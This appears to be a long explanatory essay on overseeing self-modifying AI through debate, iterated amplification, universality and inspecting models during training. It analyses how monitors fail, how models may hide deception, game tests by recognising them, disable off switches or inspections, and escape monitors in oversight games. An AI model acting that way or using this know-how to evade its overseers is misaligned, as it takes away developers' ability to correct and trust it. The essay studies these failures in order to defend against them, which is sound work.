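Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is wrong, and neither agent knows which. The estimator can be certain that the argument is wrong and still give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90 percent is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so it gains nothing on average. The estimator's probabilities are therefore efficient estimates relative to the prover. An ordinary overseer's score lacks this property.

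Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions, where d is the depth of the argument and ρ measures how sensitive it is to errors. The proof assumes that a model of the kind being trained can answer the question and every subquestion correctly, and that the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of changing, however the errors are related.

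The paper illustrates stability with a drug that two-thirds of the studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10.

For dishonest provers, the theorem sets a limit on what they can earn. Whatever strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

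(chance that the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The designers can make η as small as they like if they allow a larger estimator. This half of the theorem holds even when the argument is unstable and nobody can answer the subquestions. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments, including some correct ones.

Sensitivity also affects how much training is needed, because developers have to run roughly ρ^d debates before the results contain a useful signal. At a depth of five, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

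The required estimator size grows with 2^(3w), where w is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the claim that the estimator needs only slightly more computation than the prover depends on keeping w small. The theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its proof constructs one using a procedure that would need the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier version of the theorem defined stability.

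### Experiments with weaker judges

*AI safety via debate* included only one experiment, a basic one with images of handwritten digits. Later experiments have used language models, often with a weaker model as the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one model, on programming and logic tasks that a computer could grade. In debate, one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It made no difference in two pairings of models, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked far less once a critic was present, apparently taking the critic's word instead. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, and a single independent critique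 provided most of the benefit with less computation.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges believed before and after the debate, because a judge may already know the answer. People's judgments improved, but AI judges improved less reliably. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent. The rise was only just statistically significant and the fall was not, so we can't conclude much about either model from these figures.

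The type of claim and the judge's setup may matter too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about disputed factual claims were right 70.1 percent of the time. AI judges did about equally well by default, but reached 78.5 percent when researchers gave them human-like personas and told the debaters about those personas.

### Checking a change before it happens

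If trainers catch a novelist agent plagiarising, they can penalise it and so train it to stop. A self-modifying agent may no longer exist by the time anybody finds a flaw in it, and its successor may be able to disable the checks. Suppose inspectors have a 1 percent chance per day of noticing a flawed successor. If the successor can switch off the inspections after one day, it goes undetected 99 percent of the time, however large the penalty.

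Inspecting the proposal before approval avoids that problem, but a rare check still stops very few bad changes. If it exposes a flaw once in a million times, the overseer relies almost entirely on the agent choosing not to propose flawed changes. The condition q × P > g is then hard to apply. For a novel, g is at most one point of score, but if training has led the agent to pursue the change itself, nobody knows how large g is or whether the agent cares about the penalty at all.

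Saunders also adapted the idea to an AI that might disconnect its off switch. Developers shut the AI down at a random time, read its memory, and penalise it if it was planning to disconnect the switch or trying to hide information. The method works only if the AI starts out safe and transparent and any attempt to become unsafe or opaque is detectable. An overseer that applied this rule to self-modifications would have to reject any successor that was harder to read, even if it performed better.

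Debate is better suited to the task because the rival can criticise a change before anyone approves it. If 300 of the coding agent's 10,000 solutions recognise the supplied tests, a rival that examined 100 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. It could then show the judge the few lines that recognise the tests. The finding that one critique provides most of the benefit suggests that developers could have a rival review every proposed change.

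A claim that the successor will behave well in every situation is harder to debate, because one exception makes it false. An argument for it is likely to have many steps that all have to be right, so prover-estimator debate would tend to reject the claim even if it were true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but a developer who wanted to keep improving the system would be tempted to overrule the rejection. The agent could instead try to build its case from overlapping evidence, so that the case didn't depend on any single test or assumption.

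In the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the bound on the estimator's size grows a millionfold when the error rate is lowered from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, roughly the rate needed for a series of 1,000 changes. The guarantee also holds only on average over a fixed range of questions, while an agent that proposes its own modifications chooses which questions are debated.

These results describe debaters at the end of training. *AI safety via debate* warns that the training process could be unsafe even if the final equilibrium is aligned. Developers should therefore train the debaters on proposals that nobody carries out, since an early mistake could otherwise alter the debaters. Developers also need a rival that has no stake in the change. If the rival is a copy of the agent and both have learned to pursue the same successor, the rival may prefer letting the change through to winning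 the debate.

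## Building a stronger overseer from earlier models

A rival critic can expose only what it has information about. Christiano's iterated amplification aims to build a better-informed overseer from a person and many copies of the previous model. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with the help of a model M. Amp(M₁) oversees the training of M₂, Amp(M₂) oversees the training of M₃, and so on.

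### What has to hold at each link

The case for the chain is an induction. It starts with a model weak enough for a person with good tools to understand. Safety then carries forward from Amp(M₁) to Amp(M₂), and likewise at every later link, if four things hold:

- Amp(M₁) still wants what the users want.
- Amp(M₁) knows every relevant thing that M₂ knows, so M₂ cannot predict errors in its score.
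- Training produces an M₂ that tries to do what the overseer rewards, and not something else that looked the same in training. Researchers call this *inner alignment*.
- A person with copies of M₂ can stay ahead of M₃ in the same way.

Whether the aims survive depends partly on how each new model learns. If every model copied its amplified predecessor perfectly, the result would be equivalent to a huge tree of people who consult one another. Hubinger hopes that developers can make such a tree safe, because they control what the people in it do. Rewarding models for approval gives a different tree, with approval-seeking models between the people. Any of those models may have learned to game the approval, so he thinks a guarantee about this tree would be hard to get. Developers could restore the tree of people by having the person score each answer by how close it is to what that person would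 have answered. But this would give up good ideas that only a model would have had.

People probably do less as the chain of models gets longer. In an exchange with Wei Dai, Hubinger expected the person to drop out of amplification fairly quickly, leaving a model that consults copies of itself. No person would then be routinely involved who might notice if the overseer's aims had drifted.

An overseer can also be smarter than M₂ without knowing everything M₂ knows, because M₂ may learn something in training that no copy of M₁ learned. In Hubinger's proposal, the overseer inspects the new model whenever that model's target for copying changes, so the overseer is always at least as strong as anything the new model learned to copy. But the new model can surpass its targets by compressing what they do, and it has to do so for the method to be competitive.

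### Knowing whatever the new model knows

Christiano tried to define what it takes for an overseer to know everything that another computation knows in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He takes the overseer's beliefs to be the answers it gives to questions. A neural network in training may not answer questions honestly, or at all, so he considers what beliefs an observer could reasonably infer from its behaviour. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, then in some sense it knows that 113,327 is prime. An observer can also assume a chess program is trying to win, and work out what it must believe about the position for its moves to make sense. Different observers may infer different beliefs. The overseer has to be better informed than the computation would be under any of these inferences, so nobody has to decide which beliefs are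 the real ones.

Somebody also has to compare the two sets of beliefs without knowing the truth. Christiano uses the standpoint of an outside judge, for instance the developers. Let E stand for the developers' expectations and E_B for the overseer's. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's if, for every quantity X with fixed upper and lower limits,

E[X | Φ] = E[E_B[X] | Φ],

where Φ is any simple fact about what the overseer and the agent believe. Whatever the developers learn about the two sets of beliefs, they still expect the overseer's estimate to be right on average. An overseer *epistemically dominates* a computation if its beliefs dominate every set of beliefs that one could reasonably infer from that computation.

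For example, suppose the overseer estimates that a retrained coding agent will cheat on 5 percent of new tasks, but the old agent's choice of training data makes sense only if it expected 60 percent. If the developers would move towards 60 percent on hearing both numbers, they think the agent knows something that the overseer missed, so the overseer does not dominate it. An overseer that had found the test-recognising solutions would have given a figure near 60 percent. In Christiano's example, an agent proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor. If the backdoor would work, an overseer that dominates the agent knows about it.

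Such an overseer would solve the informed oversight problem. Suppose the agent chooses output y₁ over y₂ because the overseer scores it higher. If the overseer scores honestly, it believes y₁ has the higher true value. The developers would trust that belief even after hearing everything the agent believes, so they should also expect y₁ to be better. This is the same result as in the efficient-estimate argument, which started from the agent's standpoint.

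No single overseer can dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore asked for a *universal* method, one that takes any computation and produces a slightly more powerful overseer that dominates it. The overseer may use the computation as a hint, for instance by reading a network's weights and activations throughout its training. He described the definition as preliminary and did not think any of the methods he listed was plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

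Even a universal method would leave some risk, because an agent could act on an assumption that the overseer considers silly and happen to be right. The outcome also depends on who judges the overseer, since developers who share a blind spot with it will trust it when they shouldn't. They can conclude only that the system appears to serve its users.

### Whether the overseer must reverse-engineer the agent

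Dai suspected that an overseer could know everything a model knows only by understanding how the model works. An overseer that understands everything the model does and also supplies its training signal is in effect writing a program, but only through the small changes that gradient descent makes. Dai doubted that this restricted kind of programming could compete with AIs that write programs freely, let alone with machine learning that ignores safety.

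Christiano answered that the overseer needs only the information the model has. His example was linear regression, a standard procedure for fitting a line to data. Running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand, but he thought the resulting model probably has no information that its user lacks.

He also allowed the overseer to rely on an intuition simply because it works, but the overseer has to do more when that intuition implies things nobody can check against past data. Alex Zhu had asked whether a team that breaks its reasoning into explicit steps could match a theorem-proving program that thinks like Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for results he reached by intuition. People might trust such a program because they had proved many of its claims. To trust its other claims too, the overseer has to believe the program is more likely to be right in general than to be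 right only where people can check.

Dai worried that the less welcome explanation might still have a probability of almost 50 percent, which seemed unsafe in a scheme that relies on many such judgments. Christiano asked where the 50 percent came from, and added that a program that is right only where people check is probably not catastrophic unless it is also working to push the system off course. That may be true for theorems, but Dai's concern seems better founded for self-modification, because the coding agent's flawed solutions are right in exactly the cases that people check, and its successor learns from those solutions.

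Even an overseer with all the training data would find some computations hard to dominate. *Towards formalizing universality* describes a program that answers questions by simulating a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer has to search for a rule that connects the atoms to the people, and test it against what it already knows about people. Christiano hoped this search would not be much harder than the search that produced the program.

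Christiano was more worried about programs whose reasoning is alien throughout. In his example, a program fills a table with numbers that satisfy certain constraints, then reads its forecast from one cell. The forecasts are good, and the other cells probably also describe something real, but nobody has labelled them. An overseer might work out the labels because they would explain both the constraints and the accuracy of the forecasts. He acknowledged that this argument was speculative.

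The definition also needs work. A commenter noted that an overseer could fail it by not knowing a random number that a developer had just thought of. Christiano agreed that the definition requires the overseer to know every fact the developers know, and that a better one would relax this requirement.

### Inspecting a model while it trains

Hubinger described to Dai how an amplified model could inspect its successor during training. Developers save versions of the new model as it trains. An amplified copy of an earlier version examines those from the next r steps, where r is the smallest number of training steps in which an attack on the overseer could develop. If it finds an attack forming, developers return to the last version before the attack began and change the training from there.

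Hubinger suggested that the overseer use a binary search instead of examining every version. It would check the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. With 1,000 saved versions, about ten inspections would find the last acceptable one. This works only if a fault stays visible once it has appeared. In his later overview, Hubinger warns that a model that has become deceptive may start to hide the fact, so inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it begins. He also says that even an overseer stronger than the model might fail, because hiding deception may be easier than finding it.

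When the overseer can't tell whether a version is acceptable, developers can reject it and retrain the model to be more transparent. The overseer therefore doesn't need to resolve every doubt, but the method becomes uncompetitive if ordinary training rarely produces a model transparent enough to pass.

Dai asked what "looking for attacks" would consist of. An overseer that knows everything the model knows defeats attacks that rely on hidden knowledge, but he thought a convincing argument would have to list every other kind of attack. Hubinger conceded this was the hard part. He hoped an overseer could avoid making such a list by approving only models it could verify were being transparent.

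*Myopia* is one property that might be easier to verify. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer its amplified predecessor would give, without regard to the consequences, so it has no reason to behave well now in order to gain something later. But if the standard is the overseer's approval, myopia does not prevent the original problem. A myopic agent would still submit the reworded novel, because the undeserved score comes immediately.

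### Oversight as a loss or as a constraint

Training reduces a number called the *loss*. For a model that learns by copying, let D measure how far its answers are from those of the amplified overseer, and let R be the overseer's estimate of the chance that the model will do something catastrophic. Developers can include oversight in the loss and minimise

D + βR,

where β sets the weight of oversight. They can also treat oversight as a constraint, minimising D alone and accepting only models for which R is below some limit.

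The choice can change which model is selected. Suppose one model has a D of 0.10 and an R of 0.05, while a safer model has a D of 0.14 and an R of 0.001. With β at 0.5, the riskier model has the lower loss, 0.125 against 0.1405. With β at 10, the safer model has the lower loss, 0.15 against 0.60. A constraint that R must be below 0.01 rules out the riskier model however well it copies.

Hubinger at first suggested to Dai that a constraint might help, because a model that already satisfies the limit gains nothing from lowering R further, so training puts less pressure on whatever the overseer misjudges. Later in the discussion, he said he preferred to put oversight in the loss. He expected transparency to be so hard to achieve that training would need a strong, steady push towards it. He also doubted that a constraint would prevent much gaming, because many models with aims of their own would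 benefit from fooling the overseer whether or not training rewarded them for it. He thought preventing that would require a more general solution, such as myopia or *corrigibility* (a willingness to accept correction).

A term in the loss can also steer the model away from deception throughout training, whereas occasional inspections may come after the model has already become deceptive. But Hubinger acknowledges that the model may overfit, obscuring its workings so that R falls while the danger remains. He leaves open whether training on the overseer's estimate would make models more or less transparent.

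Developers could train on one overseer's estimate, R, and keep a differently built inspection tool out of training. If R falls but the separate tool still finds problems, R has probably stopped measuring what it should. The tool stays informative only if developers rarely use it to reject models. If they discard 100 models and keep the first one that passes, they are selecting for models that fool the tool, though far more weakly than gradient descent would.

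### Flaws that training finds by itself

Inspecting a model for an attack assumes that the model is planning one. But as Dai pointed out, training can also reinforce reasoning that accidentally triggers a flaw in the overseer, in which case there is no planned attack for an inspector to find.

Hubinger expected the most worrying attacks to come from the model, because the training process is much less sophisticated than the model. Dai gave three reasons to doubt this. A crude training process with enough computing power could eventually find every flaw in the overseer. Better training methods would search for flaws more effectively, and the plan has to adopt them to stay competitive. Near the start of the chain, the overseer is so weak that even a moderately sophisticated training process might exploit it.

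Hubinger withdrew the word "dumb" but kept the assumption that training is slow and continuous. If so, there should always be an earlier model that, once amplified, can oversee the current one. For the earliest models, he relied on people with good interpretability tools. Dai was not convinced that training would stay slow. He argued that people sometimes improve things in leaps, and imagined gradient descent with an added pattern recogniser that predicts where a series of small steps is heading and jumps there. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods were not smooth.

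Slow training gives the overseer more chances to notice a flaw, but the overseer must be able to recognise it. An overseer that slightly overrates confident writing will approve every version, even though each is slightly more confident than the last. Christiano's definition suggests a more complete answer. He accepted that a search through many computations may find one that tricks the overseer, and proposed that the overseer should then dominate the whole process, including the search. Such an overseer would know that training had selected for confident writing and would score it lower, but nobody has shown how to build one.

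Dai and Hubinger were also partly discussing different problems. Hubinger wanted each model to learn its answers by copying, with oversight as an extra signal. Christiano expected to need reinforcement learning for the answers too, which creates many more judgments that could be exploited during training. Hubinger was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up copying. But in his overview, he sees one possible benefit in rewarding approval, which is that the model may learn to supply more helpful information and so make the next overseer stronger.

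### What the overseer costs

A team of many copies uses more compute than one copy. If the overseer uses k times as much compute per action as the agent and scores a fraction f of the agent's actions, oversight adds k × f times the compute needed to run the agent. In Christiano's example, the overseer uses ten times as much compute per action. If it scores more than one action in ten, oversight uses more compute than the agent. If it scores one in 100, oversight adds only 10 percent. He thought even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

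An agent with so few scores has to learn mostly from unscored experience, which Christiano calls *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. Dai asked whether this would be competitive, and another reader doubted that a few scores contain enough information to identify what the overseer wants. Dai also suspected that an agent may have to use much of its computing power to predict a complicated overseer, leaving less for finding good actions, whereas an agent trained on a simple reward can test many possible actions against it.

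Overseeing self-modifications takes less computation overall because they are rare. If an agent proposes one change per million ordinary actions, an overseer that uses 100,000 times as much computation as an action can review every proposal and add only 10 percent to the total. But the agent also gets few scored proposals to learn from. Christiano suggested presenting important but rare decisions more often in training and reducing their rewards in proportion, so that they keep the right overall weight. He thought simulations would help with the rarest decisions, but said that nobody really knew how to handle them.

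### How success falls as the gap grows

The chain depends on amplification keeping the overseer ahead of the model it oversees. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones without amplification. They set language models against each other in four games where one side, the *Guard*, tries to catch or stop the other, the *Houdini*.

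In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one secret killer among the players. In the debate game, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its original tests, and the Guard audits the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from a monitor over five simulated months, and a third model decides what happens.

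The researchers rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini on the Elo scale from chess. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. A model rated 400 points above another on the site should win about 10 votes in 11. They used the fitted trends to calculate how often oversight with the best number of intermediate steps would succeed against a Houdini rated 400 general points above the Guard.

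| Game | Houdini's skill as models improve | Guard's skill as models improve | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap grows. Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but its 51.7 percent is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger models inserted working flaws more often, but their working flaws were no harder to detect. Even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half of their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10 percent estimate seems to depend heavily on extrapolating the fitted lines.

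Engels and colleagues also worked out when a chain of overseers beats one large step. Splitting the gap makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. To see the trade-off, suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, that both sides improve at the same rate, and that the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard. Their formula then gives:

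| Number of steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps work best here, but the chain still fails two times in three. Smaller steps cannot raise the success rate of a single step above 91 percent, the Guard's rate against an equally capable Houdini, so a long chain fails at some point. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best. To make a long chain reliable, developers need oversight in which the Guard almost always beats an equally capable Houdini.

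These numbers do not estimate how well Christiano's plan would work. The Guards were not amplified and could not read the Houdinis' internal activity, so they lacked the two advantages the plan relies on. The models also played villains under instruction, and a trained tendency to deceive might look different. Engels and colleagues measured single steps instead of running the chain, then multiplied the results as if they were independent. They warn that errors in a real chain might build up or cancel out. The games also test whether a Guard catches a bad model, whereas the chain needs the Guard to produce a good one that can serve as the next Guard.

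The 2018 amplification experiments ran the cycle repeatedly, but on toy problems in which the model had nothing to hide. No one seems to have tested a series of amplified overseers on models that have learned something worth hiding.

### When the agent designs the next model

Christiano was less worried about agents that design other agents than about programs that work for no known reason. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he considers a process f that designs a new reasoning process g. If f has good reason to think g will work, an overseer that dominates f knows that reason too, and can use everything f knew to examine g. By the same argument, an overseer that dominated the coding agent would know which of its solutions detect the supplied tests. But g may have flaws that f didn't notice, so the overseer must also dominate g before relying on it.

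Hubinger's inspections suit an agent that proposes to retrain itself, because its weights still change step by step and developers can save and inspect versions along the way. They are less suited to a rewritten program or a network with a new design, which has no such intermediate versions. Developers could train the new design from scratch under the old overseer, but this would take more time and probably require new inspection tools.

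The agent must also be unable to edit its overseer. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, describes two safeguards. One system keeps its verifier and activity log outside the parts the agent may change. Another requires that someone other than the optimising program control the specifications and evaluation criteria. According to the survey, people still have to test whether the protected checks are good enough, and revisit proofs and tests whenever a change affects their assumptions. A chain of overseers requires this rechecking at every stage, because each stage deliberately replaces the overseer.

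Gumbau Mezquita argues that certifying each stage never certifies that the system will stay safe. That is correct if each certificate covers only the present model. But for the induction to work, each review also has to establish that the next overseer can do its job. Before Amp(M₂) replaces Amp(M₁), developers could test both on the same set of models with planted flaws. If the new overseer misses flaws that the old one catches, the developers have a good reason to keep the old one, even if M₂ is better at everything else.
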